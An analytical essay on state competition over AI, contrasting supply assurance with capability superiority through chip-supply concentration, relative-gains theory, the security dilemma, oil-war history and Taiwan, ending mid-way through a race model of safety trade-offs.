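# Supply assurance and capability superiority as motives in AI competition between states

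## What are the two motives, and how do they differ?

States now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), much as they have over oil, warships and nuclear technology. Governments forbid the sale of advanced chips to rivals, hold back minerals that chipmakers need, subsidise data centres and court the companies that build the most capable systems. They have at least two motives. Some want supply assurance, meaning reliable access to the chips, electricity and software that AI requires, while some want capability superiority, meaning better AI than anyone else's. The two motives can look the same from outside, since either leads a government to buy chips and build power stations, but a promise of reliable supply would affect them very differently.

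A state seeking supply assurance wants enough AI inputs, at tolerable cost, that no one else can cut off. A state seeking capability superiority wants more capable AI than its rivals, whatever its own level. Every state could, in principle, have supply assurance at once. If Japan has secure access to all the computing power it needs, that does not in itself stop Brazil from having the same. Superiority is exclusive, because only one state can be ahead of all the others. A state can gain superiority by improving its own AI or by holding back someone else's, whereas a state that wants only assurance has little to gain from a rival's shortage.

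### What AI needs, and who controls it

AI inputs are what a state needs to build or use AI: chips, chipmaking machines, minerals, electricity, data centres, skilled people and access to models. Their number of suppliers ranges from one to many. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared how concentrated their supply is using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

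By this measure, the market for frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) looks fairly competitive, with about a dozen providers sharing their use and an index near 1,150. But most users reach these models over the internet, on machines the developer controls, and a state cannot stockpile that kind of access. The developer or its government can cut it off. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing consent. A state can keep a copy indefinitely, but the copy won't improve as newer models overtake it.

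Data centres hold the chips that train and run AI models, and many states rent theirs from cloud companies. The cloud market's concentration score of 1,410 understates the risk to a foreign government because it counts Amazon, Microsoft and Google as separate suppliers. All three are subject to US authority, so a single order from Washington could bind them all. A state that builds its own data centres avoids this risk, but the buildings cannot be moved, which leaves them vulnerable to attack. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's use of drones against data centres as a sign of this vulnerability.

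Nvidia is the main independent seller of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI's calculations. AMD is its chief competitor, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei among the companies that design their own. Designing chips is a separate business from making them. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC underlie virtually every frontier model. Three firms make essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor (a concentration index of 4,174), and one firm does close to ninety percent of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor (8,100). Finished chips are easy to stockpile because they are small, durable and expensive for their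 size, but stockpiled chips lose value relative to newer ones even though they keep working.

The supply of chipmaking machines is the most concentrated part of the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems that print the most advanced circuits, so that market scores 10,000, the maximum, on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. A chipmaker that owns one of these machines still needs ASML's parts and engineers to keep it running. Chipmakers also depend on other suppliers. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan are major makers of silicon wafers. Japanese firms such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the printed pattern, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products sell high-purity gases. Wafers can be stockpiled, but photoresists expire too soon to be stored for long.

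China dominates the minerals. Akimitsu's index is close to 9,800 for gallium production, 8,649 for graphite processing, 8,100 for rare earths and 6,241 for cobalt refining, and even the cobalt figure corresponds to one country with nearly four-fifths of the market. These minerals are the easiest inputs to store and, in the long run, perhaps the easiest to replace. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, which is common, but other countries lack the refineries. Akimitsu also points out that a mineral is such a small part of a chip's cost that a higher price barely matters to the buyer. For supply assurance, the threat is a cut-off, the withdrawal of an input on which another state depends.

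Electricity and skilled people are the two inputs that a state mostly has to find at home. A government can store fuel, but it can hardly store enough electricity for a large data centre. Rostoum reports that new grid connections in the United States take years, and no foreign power is responsible for that delay. A state cannot keep skilled people in reserve either, though Clancy and Naugle treat a skilled workforce as something it can create, with a delay and at high cost, or recruit from abroad.

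A state can assure its supply of some inputs by stockpiling them, but for others it must rely on its own production, on a contract, or on the supplier needing something from it in return. *Sovereign AI* (2025) accordingly treats a country's control over its AI as a continuum. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) takes a similar approach to twelve countries and blocs, assessing autonomy (control over AI capabilities) separately from resilience (the ability to sustain them through a shock). It classes only the United States and China as fully sovereign. "Fully" seems generous, given that Mulani also writes that no nation can escape the chokepoints, and that the American AI industry relies on Dutch machines and Chinese minerals.

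### Absolute and relative gains

In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations argued over a closely related distinction between absolute gains, which are what a state gets from a bargain, and relative gains, which are how much it gets compared with a rival. Liberal institutionalists, who thought that international institutions could help states cooperate, mostly assumed that states care about absolute gains. Realists, who start from the premise that there is no authority above states, replied that a state has to consider what other states gain as well as its own gains.

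Joseph Grieco gave the realist case its best-known statement in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He took over a remark by Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the time, that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" If a bargain divides its benefits two to one, the state with the larger share may use the surplus to damage or destroy the other. Grieco put this into a formula. Let *V* be a state's own payoff and *W* its partner's. The state's utility is then

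*U = V − k(W − V)*

where *k* measures how sensitive the state is to a gap. Take Waltz's two-to-one split from the side of the state that gets 1 while its partner gets 2. Its utility is 1 − *k*. With *k* at 0.2, as between close allies, the bargain is worth 0.8 and the state accepts. Once *k* rises above 1 the state turns the bargain down, although the bargain would have made it richer.

Two replies came in 1991. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that relative gains are a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but a much smaller one when there are more, because a state that refuses a bargain to avoid falling behind one partner falls behind all the others that keep trading. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, challenged the formula's starting point. The states in Powell's model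 care only about their own absolute gains, and their behavior depends on their situation, above all on whether a state could profitably turn an advantage into force. If it could, the other state behaves as if it cared about relative gains, but if war is too costly to be worth it, that state cooperates, even though its preferences are the same.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it omitted other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco had objected to. Powell defended the practice of trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints.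 In a note to *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), Powell said more bluntly that a separate term for relative gains may belong in some models but not in all.

A state that seeks supply assurance wants absolute gains, while one that seeks capability superiority wants relative gains. Snidal found that relative gains matter most when there are only two competitors, which is roughly the situation at the frontier of AI. If Powell is right, a state's desire for a lead is not fixed. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay for students, concludes from Powell's work that how much a state worries about relative gains is an outcome that needs explaining.

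The same essay contains an objection to the whole distinction: anything worth fighting over can be divided, and when two states divide a fixed amount, more for one is less for the other, so all gains are relative. This is partly true for AI inputs. Rostoum describes TSMC's capacity as tight and puts the growth in demand for computing power at about five times a year since 2020. In a year when the factories cannot make more chips, a chip that goes to one country does not go to another, and not every state can have enough. But the supply of inputs can grow as more factories, mines and power stations are built, while only one state can be in first place.

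### A question that separates the motives

Suppose a state were certain of all the inputs it wanted. Would it stop trying to get ahead?

Two hypothetical states, Arden and Brava, each value secure access to AI inputs at 60 on a common scale of national benefit. Arden values being ahead of its rivals at 5, and Brava values it at 80. An all-out effort to take the lead reduces a state's benefit by 20. For simplicity, the example assumes that the effort always succeeds and that the leader can then make everything it needs at home. A state that doesn't make the effort has an even chance of losing its supply, so its expected benefit from access is 30.

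| | No effort, supply at risk | Effort to lead | No effort, supply guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 30 | 60 + 5 − 20 = 45 | 60 |
| Brava | 30 | 60 + 80 − 20 = 120 | 60 |

While supply is at risk, both states race, so an observer could not tell them apart by their conduct alone. Their conduct differs once both have a supply guarantee, which is a commitment, backed by law, stocks, contracts or mutual dependence, that the inputs will keep flowing. Arden then stops, because 60 without the effort is better than 45 with it, while Brava keeps racing for its 120.

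The guarantee lowers the value of the lead to Brava from 110 to 80, so it would stop Brava as well if racing cost 90. Uncertainty about who will win also discourages Brava from racing, but only weakly. At a cost of 20, and with its supply guaranteed, Brava should keep racing as long as its chance of winning is better than one in four. Arden, which values the lead at only 5, should not race at any odds. Two states like Arden can both get everything they want, but two states like Brava cannot, because only one can hold the lead.

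Real governments would struggle to fill in these numbers. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes governments and companies that spend heavily on the contest without a clear vision of what "winning" looks like. The phrase "all the inputs it wanted" is also a problem if a state wants more chips than its rival, because guaranteeing everything it wants would then guarantee it the lead. The question only works if the quantity is fixed in advance by what the state's own hospitals, firms and armed forces need.

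Brava's 80 may come from fear rather than pride. Grieco distinguished states that want the highest possible rank from what he called "defensive positionalists", which compare themselves with others because they fear that others may get ahead. He thought that some states may be rank-seekers but that all are defensive positionalists. A state may therefore want a lead only because it fears a rival's lead. Such a state might settle for a tie if it were confident that the tie was real, but a state that enjoys being first would not. Guaranteed chips alone would satisfy neither, because one fears what the rival has and the other resents it.

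### Security seekers and gain seekers

Peaceful and aggressive states alike can seek either supply assurance or capability superiority. In GW Research (2011), the political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes states that want only security and would keep things as they are from "greedy" states that want to change them. Andrew Kydd's game-theoretic work on trust between states uses the same division. That division concerns what a state means to do with its power, while the two motives differ in what would satisfy the state, whether that is having enough or having more than other states.

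| | Wants supply assurance | Wants capability superiority |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks security** | A small state stores two years' worth of chips and keeps an open-weight model on its own servers, so that its hospitals and air defences can outlast an embargo. | A state tries to have the best models for cyberattack because it expects a hostile neighbour to use such models first. |
| **Seeks gain** | A state lays in chips and minerals before invading a neighbour, so that sanctions cannot ground its drones. | A state wants the most capable AI in the world in order to dictate borders and trade terms to the rest. |

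Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019) provide a precedent for classifying states on two scales at once. They objected to ranking states on a single scale from contented to revolutionary, and separated the wish to change the balance of military power from the wish to change the rest of the international order.

Guaranteed supply may not bring calm, because it would give the invader in the lower left exactly what it wants and harm its neighbour. The state in the upper right shows that racing does not prove greed. In Glaser's theory, two states that both seek only security can end up competing through the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The right response depends on whether a state is greedy or insecure. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, gives deterrence as the standard prescription against a greedy state, but writes that the solution for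 an insecure one is "not so simple".

### Where the motives blur

A supply of the best chips can help a state gain a lead over its rivals, so an argument for superiority can be made in the language of supply assurance. Rostoum's article does this. She calls for governments to make "securing adequate supply" their priority and compares computing power to energy reserves, which sounds like supply assurance. But she also wants American export controls (rules that forbid selling or giving access to a technology abroad without a licence) to keep China short of computing power and to stop Huawei's chips from catching up with Nvidia's. "Adequate" therefore means more than China has, and an American government with all the chips it could use would still fail by this standard if Huawei caught up.

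The two motives can also be confused when a state seeks a lead so that it never has to depend on anyone. Of Mulani's twelve countries and blocs, the two that count as fully sovereign are also the two with frontier industries, so a government could reasonably conclude that only the leaders are safe. This reasoning is stronger for some inputs than for others. A country can store last year's models if they meet its needs, but if its firms and armed forces need this year's, it has to build them or trust whoever does.

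Clancy and Naugle offer a way to distinguish the two motives. They measure AI sovereignty as the share of a nation's AI computing power and frontier models that comes from its own sources, and national power in AI by the totals, domestic and foreign. A state that runs 10 units of computing power, all its own, scores 1 for sovereignty. A state that runs 100 units, 60 of them its own, scores only 0.6, but it would still have six times as much computing power as the first if it lost every foreign supplier. Neither measure includes a rival's computing power. Clancy and Naugle expect arms races to become a danger when governments start to base decisions on how their computing power compares with a rival's, and a state that was first worried about its supply may well come to do so.

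## How does fear of losing supply lead to escalation?

A state that wants only supply assurance loses nothing when a rival does well, yet its precautions can start a race. For example, a country might run its hospitals, banks and air defences on chips made abroad. Its government sees a supplier cut off another country and begins to expect the same. It pays for its own chip factories, although imports are cheaper. A rival notices the factories, cannot be sure what they are for, and restricts exports of the machines and minerals they need. The government takes this as proof that its fear was justified and builds more factories.

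Neither side has to want a lead for this sequence to occur. It can stop at any point, since the country may find another supplier or the rival may not object to the factories.

### The price of insurance

Suppose that a cut-off would cost a state 100, and that domestic capacity, which would spare it the whole of this loss, costs 8. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off, the state expects to lose *p* × 100 by doing nothing. It should build when

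*p × 100 > 8*

which means once it puts the chance above 8 percent. A government does not have to think a cut-off likely to reach that point. If the factories will last ten years, 8 percent over their lifetime is about 0.8 percent in any one year, and few governments could be confident that a foreign supplier is safer than that.

Building domestic capacity looks attractive in this example because it costs only 8, compared with a loss of 100 if supply is cut off. Capacity that cost 40 would be worth building only if the chance of a cutoff were above 40 percent. A plant that cost 8 but covered half the loss would be worth building only if that chance were above 16 percent. The most advanced chips are near the expensive end, since a country that wanted to make them alone would have to replace ASML as well as TSMC.

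A rival's reaction can quickly increase the amount a state will spend to protect its supply. Suppose a cut-off would cost the state 100 units. If the state puts the chance of a cut-off at 10 percent, it will pay up to 10 for full protection. If new export controls raise its estimate to 40 percent, it will pay up to 40, so controls meant to slow the state down have given it a reason to spend up to four times as much.

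A supply guarantee stops a state from building only if it brings the state's estimate of the chance of a cut-off below the threshold, which is 8 percent in this example. The supplier's sincerity makes no difference unless the state believes it. Suppose a state puts the chance of a cut-off at 20 percent and expects the guarantee to prevent half of the cut-offs that would otherwise happen. The remaining risk is 10 percent, so the state still builds. It would stop only if it expected the guarantee to prevent more than 60 percent of them, or more than 80 percent if its initial estimate were 40 percent. That much confidence is hard to reach because the state would need the guarantee most during a confrontation with the country that gave it.

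A guarantee can also reduce the size of the loss. If a stockpile on the state's own soil cut the damage from 100 to 32, the threshold would rise to 25 percent, and a state that saw a 20 percent chance of losing supply would not need to build the factories. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) describes a guarantee of this kind. White residents of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, feared a mass exodus in which the last to leave would get the least for their property. A proposed "safety net" promised fair payment to anyone who left, and Jervis expected more of them to stay as a result, because nobody would have to rush to leave first.

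### Why precautions alarm others

Jervis argues that states face a security dilemma because, unlike a householder who puts bars on the windows, they have few ways to protect themselves without threatening others. One of his examples is Britain's need to secure its supplies. Britain depended on imports in war as well as in peace, so it needed a navy that could prevent a blockade. But such a navy could also stop any other country's trade, and Germans regarded their colonies and shipping as hostages to it. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that this fleet could only be a weapon of attack.

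Jervis argues that countries that are not self-sufficient must try to keep supplies flowing in wartime. He says this partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. If an international authority could guarantee access, he writes, "this motive for control would disappear". There is no such authority, so even a state content with its borders may try to expand to secure its supplies.

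The dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, because a state can then make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe. It is also milder when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a state can then arm defensively without alarming others. With most AI inputs, however, other states can't easily tell whether the intended use is hostile. A gallium stockpile is fairly unthreatening, but a government planning an invasion might build one too. A large data centre looks the same from outside whether it is analysing medical scans or preparing cyberattacks.

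Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the degree of suspicion depends on the country as well as the technology. If a government can direct private firms, or if its civilian and military industries are closely linked, foreigners will assume that chips bought for civilian work may end up in weapons. Kot follows American policy towards China from the 1990s and finds that export controls broadened as it became harder to separate private from state and civilian from military. Kot acknowledges that the evidence comes from one pair of states. A government that simply wanted to stay ahead could also be expected to broaden its controls.

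Governments make escalation more likely when they forget that their actions can look threatening to others. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that no country had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was contemplating aggression. Jervis uses the exchange to show that a state that thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious will treat any objection as evidence that the objector is hostile. A government that has built chip factories purely to protect its supply is likely to see new export controls as evidence of hostility too.

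### From dependence to coercion

The fear of a cut-off is most reasonable where a few organisations control the trade. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that many global networks concentrate power, whereas liberal scholars of globalisation expected mutual dependence to spread it. Newcomers tend to join whichever bank, exchange or platform already has the most connections, because these services are more useful when others use them. A few therefore become hubs, which are hard to leave unless many others leave at the same time. Companies build hubs for profit, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other states.

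A state that controls the hub of a network can read the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Governments have used SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, in both ways. According to Lawfare, American agencies drew on its data after the 11 September 2001 attacks to pursue groups that financed terrorism, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed it to cut off Iranian banks.

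A government also needs domestic institutions that let it give such orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could exploit the internet for surveillance but lacked the institutions to shut other states out of it. They also exclude commodities with many sellers, because buyers can go elsewhere. Cloud computing is more like SWIFT than like a commodity such as wheat. A foreign ministry that runs its AI in an American company's data centre has to consider that the US government might monitor it as well as cut it off.

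If many countries protect themselves against such pressure separately, all of them can end up worse off. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, prove this in a model where one powerful country, the hegemon, supplies a service that works better the more countries use it. Their main example is finance. Governments first decide how far to tax or subsidise the hegemon's service and the home-grown alternative. The hegemon then tells each foreign firm to pay or lose access. A firm accepts if

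*V − T ≥ V₀*

where *V* is its profit with access, *T* is the payment and *V₀* is its profit without access. The hegemon charges as much as it can, *T = V − V₀*, which leaves the firm with *V₀* whether it accepts or refuses.

A government that foresees this can help its firms only by raising *V₀*, the value of going without the hegemon's service. In the simplest version of the model, its best policy is to bar its firms from that service and subsidise the home alternative, and other governments do the same. More generally, when one country withdraws, the shared service becomes less useful to those who remain, which can encourage them to withdraw too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

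Suppose, for illustration, that the shared service is worth 100 to each country, and that going without it is worth 60 to a country that has not prepared and 70 to one that has. The hegemon would leave an unprepared country with 60, so every country prepares, goes without the service, and gets 70. Each could have had 100 if it had not feared coercion, and the hegemon collects nothing because it has no customers.

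The hegemon can do better by restraining itself. If it could commit to taking only a fifth, each country would keep 80 by staying, which beats the 70 from leaving, and the hegemon would earn 20 from each. Clayton and colleagues suggest that powerful countries support international institutions partly for this reason. A supply guarantee can therefore benefit the supplier, at least if it wants revenue or influence. But a supplier that wants to keep a rival weak may be happy for the rival to pay for an inferior alternative.

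Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation is an extreme result. They also find that coercive power rises steeply as a supplier approaches a monopoly. A supplier that controls 85 percent of an input has much less power than one that controls 95 percent, because the additional 10 percent available elsewhere gives a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. Countries might therefore get much of the security they want from modest second sources, without dividing the world economy. This is more encouraging for gallium, which other countries could refine, than for ASML's lithography machines, which have no second source.

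### Expected trade and the choice of war

Nobody goes to war in that model, but Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) tries to explain why a dependent state sometimes does. Liberals argue that trade brings peace because war would interrupt it, and realists that trade makes states vulnerable. Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on what a state expects. In his trade expectations theory, a dependent state tends to keep the peace while it expects to keep good access to trade, and becomes more willing to fight when it expects to lose that access, even if trade is currently strong.

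*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) describes the central example of Copeland's theory. A self-sufficient state has an economy of 100. Trade raises it to 110, but the state reorganises its industry around the imports, so losing them would shrink the economy to 85. Copeland measures the state's dependence as the full drop of 25, from 110 to 85. In his view, liberals count only the gain of 10 from trade, and realists count only the loss of 15 from the original 100.

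The example can be taken a step further. If *q* is the chance that trade continues, a trading state can expect

*110q + 85(1 − q)*

which is better than the 100 of self-sufficiency only if *q* is above 60 percent. Once the state has specialised, it cannot go straight back to 100. If a war to secure its supplies would be worth 95 after all costs, it would do better to fight once *q* fell below 40 percent. Nothing about its current trade needs to have changed.

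A state's expectations of trade can fall through what Copeland calls a trade-security spiral. The state doubts its partner's reliability and tries to reduce its dependence or to increase its control over other suppliers. The partner sees a growing threat and restricts trade, which makes the state's doubts worse.

Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that a state that has lost its trade can adapt and recover to its earlier level of 100, so the long-run loss is smaller than Copeland implies. Copeland answers that returning to 100 after five years means little if other powers have meanwhile grown to 115, 120 and 130. His reply is reasonable for a theory of great powers, but it changes the motive. A state that wanted only enough supply would be satisfied with 100, whereas Copeland's states worry about their position relative to others because they think their survival depends on it. Their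 fear of losing supply is therefore partly a fear of falling behind.

Copeland's evidence is also open to dispute. He reports that trade expectations mattered in 86.7 percent of his cases, which cover great-power crises and wars from 1790 to 1991. Benjamin Fordham points out that the sample includes only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them. It therefore leaves out long stretches of peace in which the value of trade may have prevented conflict, such as Anglo-American relations after the Venezuelan boundary crisis of 1895–96. Gartzke thinks the emphasis on future trade adds little to the older argument about what states stand to lose by fighting. Richard Maass notes that in most of the cases the powers were competing over some third region, and had not simply stopped trading with each other. A conflict over Taiwan would fit that pattern.

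### What oil-dependent powers do

Oil is the obvious historical comparison, since armed forces cannot fight without it. In *Black Gold and Blackmail*, Kelanic (2020) asks why some great powers protect their oil by saving fuel and others by conquest. She argues that the real danger is a blockade, since a seller's embargo is hard to enforce because the buyer can turn to the world market. A state's vulnerability depends on its petroleum deficit, the gap between what it produces and what it needs, and on how easily an enemy could stop its imports.

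Kelanic's theory, as PRIO summarises it, ranks the possible responses by cost. A state can become more self-sufficient, for instance by stockpiling oil. It can seek indirect control by allying with an oil producer, or take the oil by annexing territory. She expects conquest only from states with large oil deficits and imports that are easy to disrupt. Early Nazi Germany relied on alliances and conservation at home, while Japan went to war in 1941.

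The insurance calculation gives the same ranking. If domestic capacity costs 8 and seizing a foreign source costs 60, no sensible government would choose conquest while it could build. Conquest is worthwhile only if building is impossible and the chance of a cut-off is above 60 percent. Chips differ from oil in an important way here, because a country without chip factories can build some, even if they are years behind the best, while a country without oil deposits cannot create them.

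### Japan in 1941

By the late 1920s, Japan depended on the United States, the country it was most likely to fight, as its largest and most stable oil supplier. Lehmann (2009) finds that Washington supplied the oil for a strategic reason, to make a realignment between Japan and Britain less likely.

President Franklin Roosevelt cut off American supplies to Japan in stages. According to FEE, a free-market foundation, he restricted exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap iron on 31 July 1940, then embargoed nearly all scrap iron and steel from 16 October. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt froze Japan's assets on 26 July and, as Nakagawa records, banned oil exports on 1 August. The British and Dutch stopped their colonies' exports as well. According to the Star-Advertiser, Japan estimated that its fuel oil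 would last two years. In return for more oil, the United States demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its forces from China and Indochina.

Japan expanded partly to gain supplies that no one could cut off, and the expansion led the United States to cut off the supplies Japan still had. A stockpile normally lets a government wait, but Japan's was shrinking every month with no prospect of replacement, so if Japan was going to fight at all, it had reason to fight soon.

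Shea thinks the timing of Japan's attack counts against Copeland's theory, because if states act on their expectations about trade, Japan should have attacked before it lost its oil supply. Copeland replies that states prefer to restore trade by diplomacy. Japan held three rounds of negotiations in 1941 and turned decisively to war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test, because a delay of several months between the oil cut-off and the war can now count as evidence for it.

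An assured supply of oil would probably not have kept the peace, even on Copeland's account. He argues that a deal with Washington would have prevented war with the United States, but that Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union. Roosevelt, he says, kept the embargo because a Soviet Union fighting on two fronts might have lost to Germany. Fordham adds that assassinations had helped bring to power Japanese leaders who would risk a war that many of them expected to lose rather than give up great-power status. Jervis claimed only that guaranteed access would remove one motive for control, and the Japanese government had others.

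### Do states fight for oil?

Emily Meierding argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that states almost never start major wars to take oil. Fighting damages the wells, and the local population may resist the occupiers. Other governments may punish the conqueror, and the foreign companies whose money and skills it needs may stay away. Buying oil is usually cheaper. States do have small clashes over territory that contains oil, and they fight for oil during wars that began for other reasons. Meierding counts Japan's invasion of the Dutch East Indies as an example of fighting for oil during an existing war, because Japan had been at war with China since 1937.

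That classification is defensible, but the United States was not at war with Japan until December 1941, and Japan's search for oil helped bring that war about. Jeff Colgan replies more broadly in *Fueling the Fire* (2013). He lists eight ways oil contributes to conflict, only one of which is a war for resources, and links between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to at least one of the eight.

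Kelanic offers another answer, which she calls the petroleum paradox. As H-Diplo/ISSF explains it, states that feel vulnerable take steps that make oil coercion less likely. Oil wars could therefore be rare because stockpiles and alliances work, but they would also be rare if governments were unafraid. Emma Ashford raises a related puzzle in her joint review of the two books, which the Atlantic Council's *Ashford in H-Diplo* (2021) introduces. US foreign policy did not change much when the country went from importing energy to producing it. If fear for its oil had been the main reason for that policy, more secure supplies should have changed it.

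Meierding and Kelanic disagree about how much governments fear losing their oil supply, but on either account we should expect governments to build stockpiles and alliances long before they invade. Competition over AI inputs is more likely to escalate through a costly exchange of subsidies and restrictions. The main danger is that this exchange would lead each side to expect the worst if a crisis started over something else.

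### Taiwan's chip production

The most likely place for such a crisis is Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories. The People's Republic of China claims the island and has never renounced using force to take it.

Many Taiwanese politicians and commentators believe that Taiwan's chip factories protect the island as a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised in 2001. Chinese industry also uses Taiwanese chips, so an attack would hurt China, and the United States has an additional reason to defend Taiwan because it cannot replace it as a supplier. An invader also could not expect to keep the factories running. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers and engineers abroad. Meierding's case against conquest is stronger for chip factories than for oil, because a conqueror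 can repair an oil well but cannot compel ASML to service a lithography machine.

The factories may also give China a reason to attack, but to deny chips to others rather than to secure its own supply. In Copeland's theory, trade restrains a state only while that state expects the trade to last, and American export controls already deny Chinese firms many of the most advanced chips that TSMC can make. The fewer chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if the factories stop. It might even gain relative to the United States by destroying them, if the United States needs them more. A blockade would threaten the world's chip supply without the risks of a landing, and Taiwan would struggle to endure one because it imports nearly all of its energy. If China wanted only supply assurance, it would do better to build its own factories, even inferior ones, than to fight for factories that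 would probably stop working.

Chips may matter little. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949 and shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. Nationalism and the island's military position would be reason enough to want it even if it had no chip industry. This history is good evidence of why Beijing wants Taiwan but weaker evidence of when it might act. Concern about the damage from a chip shortage could still sway a government that is already considering war.

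Other countries' precautions also affect that calculation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that the United States make high-end chips at home to avoid the risks in Taiwan. This is sensible insurance, because the loss would be enormous and the chance of a war within the life of a factory is not negligible. But every advanced factory that opens in Arizona reduces what the United States would lose if Taiwan fell, and so weakens one of its reasons for defending the island. Taiwan's government has tried to keep TSMC's newest processes at home, which helps preserve the protection the island gets from its chip industry but also gives TSMC's customers more reason to build elsewhere.

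## How does the wish for a lead lead to escalation?

A government that wants capability superiority can never feel fully secure, because every advance by a rival reduces its lead. How far it will go depends on how much it values the lead. Coming second in most industries only means earning less money, but some analysts expect the state that comes second in AI to lose the ability to defend itself. A government that believed them might take great risks to avoid coming second.

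### Why a lead might be decisive

The case depends mainly on AI that does AI research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the copies made research only ten times faster overall, they would make a decade of progress in a year.

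A small lead could then matter a great deal. Suppose one country reaches this point six months before another. By the time the second country gets there, the first has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. But the first country is still only six months ahead on the calendar, so it would have to use its advantage quickly.

The acceleration may already have begun. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point to the crucial role AI coding agents now play in AI engineering, though they acknowledge that sceptics expect procurement and production to slow the effects.

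Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of military advantage. A country might gain a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's power grid and other infrastructure but leave its nuclear weapons usable. Or it might learn to find every submarine and mobile launcher, or to shoot down every missile, which would give it what they call a "strategic monopoly" over everyone else.

### Why it might not be

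The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone could get such a monopoly. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so being bigger or richer gives the enemy little protection. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon's paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House.

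A state could escape this only if AI made possible either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would need thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle warheads into the attacker's territory. Fearon notes that Russia, worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that those defences could not stop.

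His argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons, and only to their vital interests. He accepts that better targeting could help a state seize other territory, and gives the example of China disabling American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead could therefore be worth a lot to China or the United States even if it never allowed either to conquer the other.

The leader might also lose its lead before it can use it. Vaynman and Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone close together, and the one in front to be unsure how large or lasting its lead is. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks that AI companies cannot yet stop skilled government hackers from stealing their work. Fearon adds that new weapons need factories, and armies need time to learn to use them. A country six months ahead might have five years' worth of new ideas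 but little added strength on the battlefield. Cyberweapons are an exception, since software needs no factory.

Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that if we assume AI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it makes no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. His engineering arguments seem strong for AI that is some years ahead of a rival's, and weaker for anything far beyond that. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that feared a disarming strike might attack first even if such a strike was impossible.

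### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors will give up to be first. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

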